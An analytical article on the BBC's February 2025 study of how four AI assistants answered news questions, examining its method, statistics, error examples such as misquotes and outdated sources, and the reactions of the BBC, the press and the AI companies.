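# The BBC's February 2025 study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news

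## Why the BBC ran the test, and how it was designed

In December 2024 the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, asked four AI assistants 100 questions about the news. The assistants were OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. BBC journalists rated the answers and found significant issues in 51% of them. The BBC published the research on 11 February 2025 as *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, written by Oli Elliott, principal data scientist in its Responsible AI team, with a foreword by Pete Archer, who runs its generative AI programme.

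### How an assistant answers, and why the BBC shuts it out

In this report, an AI assistant is a chatbot that can search the web. It uses a language model, a program trained on a huge body of older text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. That training text doesn't cover last week's events, so when a user asks about a recent flood or election, the assistant searches the web, picks a few pages from the results and passes their text to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer, usually with links to the pages, sometimes attached to particular sentences.

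Each step can fail. The search may turn up a page two years out of date. The model may misrepresent a good page, or fill a gap from its training. A link may be attached to a sentence that the linked page does not support. Some coverage left out the search step. Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy* wrongly reported that the BBC gave each chatbot 100 BBC stories to summarise. That would have been an easier test, since the assistants would not have had to find the right story first.

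The BBC normally keeps these tools off its site. Websites usually do this with robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated visitors may not read, but compliance is voluntary. In October 2023, *Generative AI at the BBC* (Talfan Davies, 2023) announced that the broadcaster had taken steps to block the crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) of OpenAI and Common Crawl, a non-profit. Talfan Davies wrote that the BBC did not believe taking its material without permission to train AI models was in the public interest, and that it wanted "a more structured and sustainable approach" with technology companies.

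OpenAI has one bot that collects training data and another that fetches pages to answer users' questions. In late 2023, Marina Adami, a journalist at Oxford University's Reuters Institute, checked which publishers blocked each bot. In *How ChatGPT’s responses change*, she found that the Guardian, CNN and the New York Times blocked only the training bot, while the BBC blocked both. Even so, when Adami asked ChatGPT for BBC headlines, it responded that it could not reach the site directly but linked to several inner BBC pages. When she asked the same question in a new conversation minutes later, it gave no headlines and referred her to the BBC's hourly radio bulletin and a news aggregator.

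By January 2025 the BBC was also worried about AI platforms misrepresenting its brand, and it already had a very public example. Talfan Davies (2025), in *An update on Generative AI (Gen AI) at the BBC*, repeated the objection to scraping and said the broadcaster would press the platforms to prevent such misrepresentation.

### The Apple dispute

Apple launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its newer devices, in Britain in December 2024. One feature combined several notifications into a single summary. In the week of the launch, some iPhone owners saw a summary under the BBC News name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the American health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. According to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the other two items in the summary, on Syria and South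 Korea, were accurate, which can only have made the false one easier to believe.

The BBC made its complaint public on 13 December, according to The Star's *BBC complains to Apple over fake news AI notification* (2024). Apple declined to comment. On 3 January, the feature produced two more false alerts within hours of each other, both covered in BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. One alert said Littler had won the world darts title before he had played the final. The other said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, apparently a garbled version of a story about a Brazilian player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva.

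Apple first offered a software update that would make the role of AI in the summaries clearer, according to Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025). Critics thought a label would not fix a false headline. Apple relented and suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps on 16 January, the date given in Axios' *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts after headline notification errors* (2025). An analysis within BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called this a rare U-turn and said publishers were harmed because false headlines appeared next to their logos.

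The BBC collected its test answers on 5 and 6 December, a week before it complained, so the study was not a response to this affair. Apple's feature also worked differently from the assistants the BBC tested. It shortened alerts already on the phone, without searching, and the software developer Willison (2024) understood it to use a small model running on the device. In both cases, the BBC feared that a false statement would carry its name. Deborah Turness, the chief executive of BBC News, drew that connection when the study came out.

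### What others had already tested

Researchers had been testing chatbots on news for about a year. In January and February 2024, a team at the Reuters Institute asked ChatGPT and Bard (Gemini's earlier name) for the top five headlines from 150 news sites in ten countries. The Reuters Institute's *'I'm unable to'* reports that ChatGPT returned no news more than half the time and Bard 95% of the time. Blocking by news sites explained part of this, as ChatGPT gave an "I'm unable to" reply to 86% of requests for sites that blocked it and 20% of requests for sites that did not. But even for sites that did not block access, only a fifth of requests produced a current top story.

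That summer the Reuters Institute put 100 questions about the British general election to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions had checkable answers, most of them taken from voting guides and fact-checkers. *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that ChatGPT scored 78% correct and Perplexity 83%, while Gemini declined to answer nine questions in ten. The marking was fairly lenient, since an answer with a small error still counted as correct if its main point was right.

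The Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University's journalism school, ran a narrower test in November. It gave ChatGPT 200 quotations from 20 publishers and asked where each came from. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), 153 of the replies were partly or wholly wrong, and ChatGPT responded only seven times that it could not answer. OpenAI objected that this was "an atypical test of our product".

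All three tests compared answers with an answer key. A key is useful for finding a wrong date or link, but it is of little use when every sentence in an answer is true and the answer still misleads, because it leaves out important parts of the story or presents a politician's phrase as fact. The BBC wanted to catch those answers as well, so it needed reviewers who knew the stories. It said its study was the first it knew of in which journalists reviewed assistants' answers to news questions. Much of the result therefore rests on the journalists' judgement.

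### Questions, access and prompt

Elliott's team took its 100 questions from topics that had trended on Google over the previous year. It kept those that BBC News had covered and that later events had not made out of date. It looked for questions that someone would ask to understand a subject rather than to look up a figure, such as "What caused the Valencia floods?", "Is vaping bad for you?" and "What did Labour promise?" Another of the BBC's examples, "How many Russians have died in Ukraine?", does seem to ask for a figure. Open questions require an assistant to select information and give context, which creates more opportunities for mistakes than a query about polling hours. The questions also reflect what people type into a search engine, which may differ from what they ask a chatbot. The error rate for news queries in general could therefore be higher or lower than the study's.

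The BBC then lifted its blocks. It confirmed to Owen (2025), writing for Nieman Lab, a Harvard site on the future of journalism, that it had changed its robots.txt for the length of the experiment. Borchardt (2025), in *Q&A with Peter Archer*, quotes Archer saying that the BBC gave access "solely for the purpose of this research". It has since put the blocks back. So the assistants had the BBC's permission to read the pages they were citing during the test, but not when ordinary users asked them questions before or after it.

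It is unclear how long the site stayed open. The BBC gives no dates for the opening, though Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) puts the whole study at a month. Search tools work largely from an index, a stored catalogue of pages that crawlers build up over time, so a company shut out for a year or more and then admitted for a few weeks might have only a thin and dated index of BBC pages. That could explain why assistants sometimes relied on outdated BBC pages when newer coverage existed, which the BBC itself could not explain. This is an inference, however, and ordinary search engines had presumably indexed the BBC all along. Perplexity also cited at least one BBC page in every answer.

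The testers began every question with "Use BBC News sources where possible" and opened a new chat each time so that one answer could not affect the next. The BBC added the prefix because it wanted to check answers against material it knew, and it noted that the assistants still cited other publishers. But few people phrase questions that way, and OpenAI's complaint that the Tow Center's test was "atypical" would also be a reasonable objection here. The prefix may have led an assistant to use a weak BBC page when a better one existed elsewhere. A second run without the prefix would have shown whether it did, but the BBC reported none.

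The BBC tested ChatGPT Enterprise with the GPT-4o model, Copilot Pro, Perplexity Pro on its default setting, and the standard version of Gemini. The first three were paid tiers and Gemini apparently was not, which could have affected the results where Gemini did worst. For the 2025 repeat, the BBC and its partners switched to free versions throughout because, according to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), most people probably use those.

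### How many answers the results rest on

Putting 100 questions to four assistants should have given 400 answers. Gemini refused 12 questions, most of them containing the names of prominent politicians, and Perplexity refused one, about a music venue in Bristol. The BBC states that 45 journalists reviewed 362 of the remaining 387 answers, and does not account for the other 25.

The ratings in the BBC's tables add up to even fewer answers: 84 each for ChatGPT and Copilot, 83 for Perplexity and 72 for Gemini, or 323 in all. Those are the numbers that 84 questions would yield after one refusal by Perplexity and 12 by Gemini. Most likely, 16 questions dropped out before the final count, and the 39 reviews beyond the 323 were second readings for the agreement test described below. The BBC confirms neither, but the percentages it published for each assistant match the smaller totals.

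Samples of this size give only rough percentages. Even if the questions had been drawn at random, a share near one half would have a margin of error of about five or six percentage points for the four assistants together and about eleven for any one of them.

The BBC also put each question to each assistant only once. When the Tow Center repeated a query, ChatGPT typically gave a different reply, wrong one time and right the next, because these systems build some randomness into their choice of words. Much of that variation evens out over 80-odd questions, but not in a single example, so a reader who typed in one of the BBC's questions the next day might well not have seen the error the BBC recorded. Archer conceded in the foreword that the research "can only scratch the surface" and that the true scale of the problem was unknown.

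### The reviewers and the scale

The BBC assigned each question to a journalist who covered the subject. That journalist reviewed the answers from all four assistants in random order, with the companies' names removed. This hid the assistants' identities fairly well, though reviewers could still have recognised some by their style. In the ten answers the BBC printed in full, all of Copilot's and none of the others end by asking for the user's opinion, and Perplexity's tend to use sub-headings. But the 45 reviewers completed 362 reviews, or about eight each, which covers only two questions and gave them little chance to learn these patterns.

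Even with the brands hidden, the reviewers were judging how machines had used their own employer's work, and in many cases articles they had written themselves. A journalist who wrote a story is the person most likely to notice a changed quotation or a missing qualification, but also the most likely to resent a clumsy paraphrase. The BBC was also in open disagreement with AI companies over the use of its content. A wrong date of death is wrong whoever checks it, but whether an adjective amounts to editorialising is much more a matter of taste. The BBC said its journalists brought the same care to the task as to their reporting. It also suggested that a regulator or research institute might be best placed to run regular evaluations, which partly acknowledges the problem of reviewers judging the use of their own work.

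Reviewers rated each answer on seven criteria.

| Criterion | What the reviewer judged |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How accurate the answer is |
| Sourcing | Whether the cited sources support its claims |
| Impartiality | How impartial it is as an answer to the question |
| Opinion and fact | Whether it makes clear which is which |
| Editorialisation | Whether it adds comment or description and attributes it to the BBC |
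| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough to understand the answer |
| Use of BBC content | How well it represents the BBC material it draws on, if any |

For each of the seven criteria, reviewers could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". For accuracy, the form defined "some issues" as "minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead the reader" and "significant issues" as inaccuracies that could. The BBC published the full wording of the options only for accuracy, so it is harder to tell where reviewers drew the line between minor and significant issues on the other criteria, such as context. The headline figure counts every answer with a significant issue "of some form", meaning a significant issue on at least one of the seven criteria.

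Because of that rule, it matters whether two journalists would have given the same marks. Reviewers had a video briefing and a written guide, and the BBC ran what it called a small test of agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The BBC reported that the test "showed moderate agreement", but did not give the figure, the number of answers tested or a breakdown by criterion. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below 0.667, and "moderate" could fall on either side of that. Since a single bad mark was decisive, the 51% could have been noticeably higher with stricter reviewers or lower with more forgiving ones.

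The BBC also didn't include any human-written answers for comparison. If the same journalists had rated a few dozen answers by a competent reporter working from the same pages, without knowing who had written them, the BBC could have judged how much of the assistants' poor results came from their own errors and how much from the 
strictness of the scale. A later test of AI tools for journalists did include human writing, though the task was summarising documents. Columbia Journalism Review found that all but one of the models beat the human-written versions on short summaries, but that the models' long summaries captured only about half the facts that the human writers had included.

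## What the journalists found in the answers

The BBC's reviewers rated the answers on seven criteria. They found significant issues on at least one criterion in 51% of answers, and at least some issues in 91%. The 51% figure is more informative, because the 91% includes answers with only one minor problem. But the 51% also includes problems other than factual errors, and a much smaller share of answers were factually wrong.

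### What the 51% counts

The appendix to the BBC's report gives the ratings for each assistant. These are the numbers of answers that reviewers rated as having significant issues:

| Criterion | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 18 of 84 | 26 of 84 | 33 of 72 | 23 of 83 | 100 of 323 (31%) |
| Sourcing | 19 | 23 | 30 | 15 | 87 (27%) |
| Context | 12 | 22 | 26 | 10 | 70 (22%) |
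| Impartiality | 10 | 14 | 18 | 7 | 49 (15%) |
| Opinion and fact | 6 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 39 (12%) |
| Editorialisation | 2 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 25 (8%) |
| Use of BBC content | 9 of 60 | 16 of 59 | 13 of 38 | 14 of 83 | 52 of 240 (22%) |

The last row covers only the 240 answers that drew on BBC material. Gemini did worst on accuracy, with significant issues in 46% of its answers, compared with 31% for Copilot, 28% for Perplexity and 21% for ChatGPT.

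The BBC's 51% is well above the rate for any single criterion because different answers failed on different criteria. If the 51% refers to the 323 answers in the table, about 165 had a significant issue. About 65 of those, a fifth of the total, had significant issues only with something other than accuracy, such as the links, context or tone. The 31% is therefore the better measure of how often the assistants got facts badly wrong.

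The ratings also overlapped heavily. Reviewers gave 422 "significant" marks, an average of between two and three per flawed answer. If the seven kinds of problem had occurred independently, about 77% of answers would have had at least one. Some answers probably had several separate problems, but the criteria also overlap. When an assistant attributes an invented claim to the BBC, a reviewer can mark the answer down for accuracy, sourcing and use of BBC content.

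The 51% could instead refer to the 362 reviews that the BBC mentions in its text, which would mean about 185 flawed answers rather than 165. However, the BBC's other percentages fit the tables. It found no sources in 26% of Gemini's answers and 7% of ChatGPT's, which would be 19 of 72 and 6 of 84, or 25 in total. The EBU later gave the same number of answers without a direct link in the first round, although it too put that round at 362 answers. Nobody outside the BBC can recalculate the 51%, because the tables do not show which marks belong to the same answer.

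The BBC reported significant sourcing errors in "over 45%" of Gemini's answers, but reviewers found them in 30 of 72, or 42%. The BBC probably excluded the seven answers that reviewers marked "don't know", which gives 30 of 65, or 46%.

### How far the assistants differed

Gemini was clearly less accurate than ChatGPT, since a gap of 24 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. ChatGPT's six-point lead over Perplexity could easily be due to chance.

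The assistants' ranking also depends on the measure. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) compares the shares of answers with any significant issue, which ran from more than 60% for Gemini to just above 40% for Perplexity. Perplexity did best by that measure but had the most answers with an accuracy problem of any size, 67 of 83. Most of these problems were minor. The three Perplexity answers that the BBC printed are all long, and a long answer has more statements that could be slightly wrong.

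The 323 answers are not independent evidence, because they came from a much smaller set of questions and one journalist marked all the assistants' answers to a given question. A confusing subject or a strict reviewer could have lowered the marks of all four assistants at once. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) discusses the same problem in AI tests that ask several questions about one passage of text. The margin of error for the 31% for accuracy therefore lies somewhere between about five and ten points. It would be about five if every answer were independent, and about ten if the four answers to each question always succeeded or failed together, which would in effect reduce the sample to 84.

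### Where the 19% and the 13% come from

In the foreword, the BBC also stated that 19% of answers citing its content introduced factual errors. Of the 323 answers, 83 used no BBC content, which leaves 240. Reviewers found 45 instances in which an assistant had wrongly reproduced a date, number or factual statement from BBC content, or wrongly attributed one to it, and 45 divided by 240 is 18.75%.

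The 19% figure is the number of errors divided by the number of answers, so it overstates the share of answers with errors if any answer contained more than one. One answer the BBC printed, about the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley, contains two wrong dates. Unless the BBC counted such an answer once, the true share is below 19%. The 31% figure for accuracy is higher because it covers all answers, including those that didn't use the BBC, and all kinds of significant inaccuracy. The 45 instances include large and small errors, counted equally. The BBC's examples include a figure of 61% for the Chrome browser's market share, when the right one was 64.6%, and a count of prisoners freed early that was a third of the correct number.

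The 13% figure has the same flaw. The foreword defines it as the share of quotes from BBC articles that the assistants had altered or that did not appear in the cited article. The body of the report lists eight faulty quotes and 62 answers that contained BBC quotes. Eight over 62 is 12.9%, so the figure divides faulty quotes by answers instead of by quotes. The total number of quotes must have been higher than 62, since Perplexity's answer about Britain's Covid inquiry alone puts at least four phrases in quotation marks. If the answers averaged two quotes each, the share of faulty quotes would be about 6%.

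If the eight quotes came from eight different answers, 13% is a correct share of answers, and the textbook margin of error puts the range at roughly 5% to 21%. The formula for that margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n the number of answers. Bowyer and colleagues showed in simulations that this method understates the uncertainty in small tests. Even with 100 questions, its "95%" ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Among other methods, they recommend the Wilson interval, which is roughly the set of true rates that would make the observed result unsurprising. For 8 of 62, it runs from about 7% to 23%.

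Eight cases are enough to show that the assistants' misquoting was not an isolated error, but too few to tell whether the rate was one answer in fourteen or nearly one in four, or to rank the assistants. None of the eight came from ChatGPT, but the BBC does not say how many of ChatGPT's answers contained quotes. If 15 did, an assistant with a true error rate of 13% would still have made no errors about one time in eight. In the 2025 repeat, the EBU reported significant problems with the quotes in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, so the first estimate may still have been close.

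### Wrong facts

The most harmful error among the BBC's examples is probably Gemini's on vaping, because someone could act on it. Asked "Is vaping bad for you?", Gemini wrote that the NHS, Britain's public health service, advised smokers who wanted to quit to choose "other methods", and named nicotine replacement therapy and medication. The NHS in fact recommends vaping to adult smokers to help them quit. According to the NHS's *Vaping to quit smoking*, people who use a nicotine vape are roughly twice as likely to succeed as those who use other nicotine replacement products, like patches or gum. Gemini was right that the NHS tells non-smokers not to start vaping, and the NHS recommends patches and gum first for pregnant smokers. But most smokers who followed Gemini's answer would have passed over the more effective method. One of the links in the answer led to a BBC article that mentioned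 free vape kits for people trying to quit.

Copilot made a subtler error when asked how Gisèle Pelicot learned of the crimes against her. Pelicot is a French woman whose husband drugged her and, over about a decade, arranged and filmed her rape by other men. Copilot wrote that she found out "when she began experiencing unsettling symptoms like blackouts and memory loss", and that medical examinations then revealed the drugs. The symptoms were real, but she learned of the crimes only in November 2020, when investigators showed her the images. In a report of her court testimony, Malay Mail (2024) described years of memory lapses that she feared were Alzheimer's disease.

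Copilot's answer contained most of the right facts, and its second paragraph mentioned that police had found the videos. But it combined these facts into a false account in which the victim uncovered the crime herself. This is a serious error because the user had asked only how she found out.

Mosley died on the Greek island of Symi in June 2024, but Perplexity's answer dated his disappearance to Wednesday 30 October and the discovery of his body to Sunday 3 November. Both dates fall on those weekdays, so perhaps the BBC article gave only the days of the week and the model supplied dates to match. An attentive reader might have noticed a problem, because the same answer mentioned "scorching temperatures" during the search and a posthumous series due to air in October. The answer also described his widow as expressing relief that he had nearly reached safety, when she had said the family was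 "taking comfort" from it. The reviewer objected to both the dates and this description, but the dates are a much worse mistake.

In December 2024, ChatGPT listed Ismail Haniyeh among the leaders of Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, although he had been assassinated that July. The BBC page it cited reported his death.

### Old pages, missing support and altered quotes

Sometimes the assistant summarised its source correctly, but the source was out of date. The BBC's testers asked for the latest on the debate over a Scottish independence referendum, and Copilot relied entirely on a BBC live page from 2022. On that page, Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, was launching a new campaign and was ready to negotiate with Boris Johnson, then prime minister. Copilot repeated this with the word "Recently" in front and left out Johnson's name. Both politicians had left office well before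 December 2024.

The error makes the answer nearly worthless to a user who asked for the latest news. It is also hard to detect, because the link is genuine and the page supports the claim. A user would notice the problem only by opening the page and checking its date, or by already knowing that Sturgeon had left office. The BBC reported a similar error in an answer that described Rishi Sunak as still in office.

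Copilot's answer on shoplifting made claims that may well have been true but that the cited pages did not contain. It cited BBC articles for police "days of action" with plain-clothes officers and for charges against four prolific offenders in Bath, but the reviewer found neither in those articles. Some of the details matched a post on the Avon and Somerset Police website, which Copilot had not cited. The reviewer also found no support for a claim that forces were working with private security firms, and the BBC could not tell whether that was true in general.

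Readers could not have confirmed the claims by checking the citations, though they would not necessarily have formed false beliefs about policing. The BBC would also have had to answer for statements it never published.

The reviewer also objected that Copilot wrote of a rise in shoplifting incidents when the source reported a rise in recorded offences. The two can differ, for instance if shops start reporting more thefts. But the objection seems harsh, because Copilot was repeating a phrase from the BBC's own question, which had asked about "the rise in shoplifting incidents".

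The clearest example of an altered quote came from Perplexity's answer about the singer Liam Payne, who died in October 2024. In a statement, his family remembered him for his "kind, funny and brave soul", wording that also appears in Associated Press' *Liam Payne’s 1D bandmates, James Corden and more friends and musicians mourn* (2024). Inside quotation marks, Perplexity changed this to "kind, loving, and brave soul", added "always" and changed "forever live" to "live forever".

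The altered quote would not have badly misled anyone about what the family felt. A newspaper would still have to correct it, because quoted words are supposed to be exact, and changing one adjective in a politician's statement or a court ruling could matter a great deal. The BBC's count of eight also includes quotes that were missing from the cited page. Perplexity's answer on Mosley, for example, quoted a police source from a BBC article other than the one it linked to, which is a much smaller fault than rewriting a family's tribute.

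### Opinion, tone and missing context

Reviewers found 23 instances in which an assistant presented a commentator's opinion as fact and cited the BBC for it, or gave only one side of a debate when the BBC had covered several. More than half were in Perplexity's answers. Perplexity also used BBC content more often than the other assistants, but that explains only part of its larger share, since it produced about a third of the answers that used BBC content.

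The most serious example concerns the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19. Asked "What has the covid inquiry found?", Perplexity included a "passive, slow and disjointed" early response in Wales among the criticisms it attributed to the inquiry's report. The quotation was accurate, but it came from Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice Cymru's *Module 2B Closing Statement* (2024), in which a group of bereaved Welsh families asked the inquiry to find against the Welsh government. The group also complained there that the government wanted the inquiry to judge it by what had seemed reasonable at the time, so the point was in dispute. Perplexity had presented one side's accusation as an official finding, which could badly mislead readers.

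The answers about the energy price cap show how loose the study's categories were. The cap, set by the regulator Ofgem, limits what suppliers may charge. ChatGPT and Perplexity both stated that increases in it applied across the UK. They do not apply in Northern Ireland, which has separate electricity and gas markets and its own regulator, as the Consumer Council's *Reminder to Northern Ireland consumers about the Ofgem price cap* (2023) explains. The BBC discussed this under missing context, which fits for most British readers, but a household in Belfast would be reading a factual error about its own bills.

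Editorialisation was the least common serious complaint and the one that depended most on the reviewers' judgement. Perplexity's account of why Iran fired missiles at Israel in October 2024 described Iran as having initially shown "restraint" and Israel's actions as "aggressive", and ended by calling the attack "a calculated response". According to the BBC, none of the sources described either country's actions in those terms. The reviewer identified the main source as an analysis by Jeremy Bowen, a senior BBC journalist.

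"Restraint" is arguably a fair paraphrase, because the same answer mentions Iran's earlier reluctance to join a wider war. "Aggressive" is harder to defend without saying whose view it is. The reviewer did not object to the sequence of events, so a reader would have learned roughly what happened, but the links to the BBC made the answer's slant look like the BBC's own.

Other complaints were about a single word or a closing line. ChatGPT and Copilot both called the safeguards in a proposed assisted dying law "strict". The MP behind the bill had described them that way, but its opponents disagreed. Copilot did add that there were strong opinions on both sides. Copilot also ended a summary of the Labour party's promises by praising "a comprehensive plan", which sounds promotional but is unlikely to mislead anyone about what Labour had promised.

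Gemini's answer to "Is Lucy Letby innocent?" is harder to judge. A jury convicted Letby, a nurse, of murdering seven babies. Gemini stated the convictions in its first sentence, then described the public debate about them, and finally left it to each individual to decide whether she was guilty. The BBC called this misleading because she is not innocent in the eyes of the law. That is a reasonable editorial objection to the last line, though someone who read the whole answer would have known about the verdict.

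## Publication, Deborah Turness's essay and the AI companies' replies

Deborah Turness, the chief executive of BBC News, published an essay on the same day as the study. In *AI Distortion is new threat to trusted information*, Turness (2025) used the findings to warn more broadly of "distortion", a new danger alongside disinformation. Disinformation usually means falsehoods that someone spreads on purpose, but distortion can happen without anyone intending it. As she defined it, distortion occurs when an AI assistant scrapes information to answer a question and produces something "factually incorrect, misleading, and potentially dangerous".

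### Turness's argument

Turness wrote that BBC News was already using AI tools and was discussing new ones with technology companies. But she also wrote that the companies developing these tools "are playing with fire". She feared that distorted answers would undermine people's "already fragile faith in facts", and she asked how long it would be before an AI-distorted headline did serious harm.

Turness said the BBC ran its own test because it could find no current research on the scale of the problem. That was an overstatement, since Elliott's report cited earlier tests by the Reuters Institute and the Tow Center.

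Turness then suggested three partial causes: assistants do not tell fact from opinion in news coverage, do not separate current from archive material, and tend to add opinions of their own. The study has examples of each, but these causes describe bad answers more than they explain them. The BBC saw only the questions and answers, so it could not tell what had gone wrong in between. None of the three would explain why Gemini got the NHS's advice on vaping wrong, or why Perplexity changed an adjective inside a quotation. Yet serious accuracy problems were much more common than serious editorialising or confusion of opinion with fact.

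Turness cited Apple as an example of how a company should respond, as it had suspended its AI summaries of news alerts a month earlier. She described another of Apple's errors. The BBC had sent out an alert that officials in Los Angeles had arrested looters during the city's wildfires, but Apple's AI summarized this as the officials being arrested. Turness called the suspension "bold and responsible" and asked whether other companies should do the same if their technology was not ready.

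Pausing answers about the news would be a much bigger step for an assistant than switching off one feature was for Apple, whose iPhone users could still read the original alerts. OpenAI would first have to decide which questions ChatGPT should treat as news, and the BBC's hundred questions included "Is vaping bad for you?" Google had already tried a narrower restriction with Gemini, which refused some questions, mostly ones that named politicians, but still did worst on those it answered. The study can't show whether a wider pause would leave people better informed, because the BBC did not look at what they would read instead.

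The BBC also did not measure harm or trust. Its reviewers were journalists, and it did not follow ordinary users to see what they did with a wrong answer. Turness raised real-world harm only as a question, but she ended with the stronger claim that distortion threatens people's ability "to trust any information whatsoever". The only audience evidence in Archer's foreword partly conflicts with that claim. He referred to earlier internal BBC research in which people were more likely to trust an answer that cited a brand like the BBC, even when the answer was wrong, so the short-run danger may be too much trust. Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* describes a later BBC survey of the public on the subject.

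### Archer's three requests

Archer's foreword was more practical, and he did not ask for a suspension. He first asked the AI companies to work with the BBC and explain how they would fix the problems it had found.

His second request was for regulation. In support, he cited research by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, which found that people who get news from public service broadcasters trust institutions more, know more about the news and are less polarised. This is fairly weak support for regulating AI assistants, because people who already trust institutions may be more likely to choose the BBC, and the finding, as Archer described it, wasn't about AI.

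His third request, for regular independent evaluations, is the best supported of the three. He also promised that the BBC would repeat the study.

Archer also wanted AI companies to disclose how often their assistants get the news wrong. He said AI applications had "no mechanism" for acknowledging and correcting their mistakes, as news organisations do. Turness also wanted talks and offered to host them. She wrote that government had "a big role to play", but did not say what rules she had in mind.

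### How the press retold the study

Some outlets described the test correctly. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* explained that the BBC had asked the assistants questions and prompted them to use its articles where possible. Others, like Computing, wrongly presented it as a test of summarising. Landi (2025), in *AI chatbots ‘unable to accurately summarise news’*, described the questions correctly in the story, but the headline and photo caption were about summaries. Two months later, Doyle (2025), in *BBC study revealing scale of AI-generated news inaccuracies is ‘crucial checkpoint’*, still treated the study as a test of how well assistants could summarise BBC articles.

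The study gives no error rate for summaries of articles pasted into a chatbot.

SiliconANGLE's *Report says companies ‘playing with fire’ as AI chatbots fail* (2025) contained several errors. It reported that Turness led the tests, that BBC staff had fed 100 articles to the chatbots, that 51% of the summaries were "incorrect or contained a falsity", and that "a further 19%" introduced factual errors. The two percentages overlap, but a reader could easily add them and conclude that 70% of the answers were false. Many of the answers in the 51% had no serious factual error.

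The BBC's tables also led to a reporting error. In June 2025 the German technology site heise online reported in *Content scraping* that 23% of Perplexity's answers had significant inaccuracies. The correct share was 28%, and 23 was the number of such answers.

### What the companies replied

The Verge asked all four companies for comment and did not immediately hear back, according to its article *BBC study reveals that AI chatbots are distorting news stories*. OpenAI did give the BBC a statement. In the part quoted in DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025), the company said it supported publishers by helping ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users find good content through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution". In the part SiliconANGLE printed, OpenAI said it had worked with partners to make the citations within answers more accurate. It also said that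 it respected publishers' preferences and that they could manage how they appeared in its search by setting rules for its crawler, OAI-SearchBot, in robots.txt.

OpenAI neither accepted nor disputed the findings, although it could have pointed out that ChatGPT had the fewest serious accuracy problems of the four assistants. The company gave no error rate of its own, did not mention outdated pages or editorialising, and did not say what it does when a publisher reports a wrong answer.

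The point about robots.txt does not address the BBC's complaint. The BBC could use the file to keep its articles out of ChatGPT's answers, but the file has no effect on how accurately ChatGPT reports an article once a crawler has read it.

SiliconANGLE reported on 12 February that only OpenAI had responded immediately. No later reply from Google or Microsoft is known. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a larger repeat of the test. DW, which had taken part, quoted OpenAI's February statement again in its report and included no new reply from any of the four companies.

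The talks that Turness had offered to host also seem to have moved slowly. In the foreword to the EBU and BBC's repeat of the study, Archer and Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director general, wrote that the EBU was talking to large technology companies on its members' behalf. But they were still inviting those companies "to enter a formal dialogue" with news organisations.

### The BBC's threat to sue Perplexity

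Perplexity eventually answered the BBC, but in a dispute mainly about copying. In June 2025 the BBC wrote to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, and threatened legal action, the first time it had done so against an AI company, according to the broadcasting trade site IBC. Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) reports that the BBC said it had evidence that Perplexity had trained its "default AI model" on BBC content and that its search results had included BBC text word for word. The BBC wanted Perplexity to stop scraping, delete its copies and propose compensation, and said it might otherwise seek an injunction.

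The BBC also cited its research on AI answers in the letter, according to Data Phoenix's *BBC demands Perplexity stop using its content*. The BBC argued that Perplexity's summaries fell short of BBC editorial standards and could damage the BBC's reputation. The Decoder's *BBC threatens Perplexity with legal action* mentions a BBC finding that 17% of Perplexity's answers contained significant errors. The study gives the same figure for answers that represented BBC content badly, which includes missing context and poor sourcing as well as errors. The study supports the complaint about reputation, but it isn't evidence of unauthorised copying, because the BBC had opened its site to Perplexity for the test and told it to use BBC sources.

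Perplexity called the claims "manipulative and opportunistic" and said the BBC misunderstood technology, the internet and intellectual property law. In a statement quoted by IBC, it also accused the BBC of being willing to do anything to preserve "Google's illegal monopoly". On training, according to heise online, Perplexity argued that it mostly gave users access to other companies' models and had based its one proprietary model on Meta's Llama. But a company can train Llama further on text of its choice, so this does not settle whether Perplexity trained its model on BBC articles. It is also irrelevant to whether Perplexity copied BBC pages to answer users' questions.

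Press Gazette's June 2026 list of publishers suing AI companies does not include the BBC. It has about six cases against Perplexity. When CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026, the company responded, "You can't copyright facts." In a case close to the BBC's worry about its name, the Chicago Tribune argues that Perplexity violates its trademark by attributing invented content to the newspaper.

### What blocking costs the BBC

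The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, tested how often AI tools cite the BBC without being told to. In late 2025 it put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini did not cite the BBC at all, while Perplexity cited it in 36% of answers. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the queries, and 52.5% of those overviews cited the BBC. ChatGPT cited the Guardian most often, in 58% of answers.

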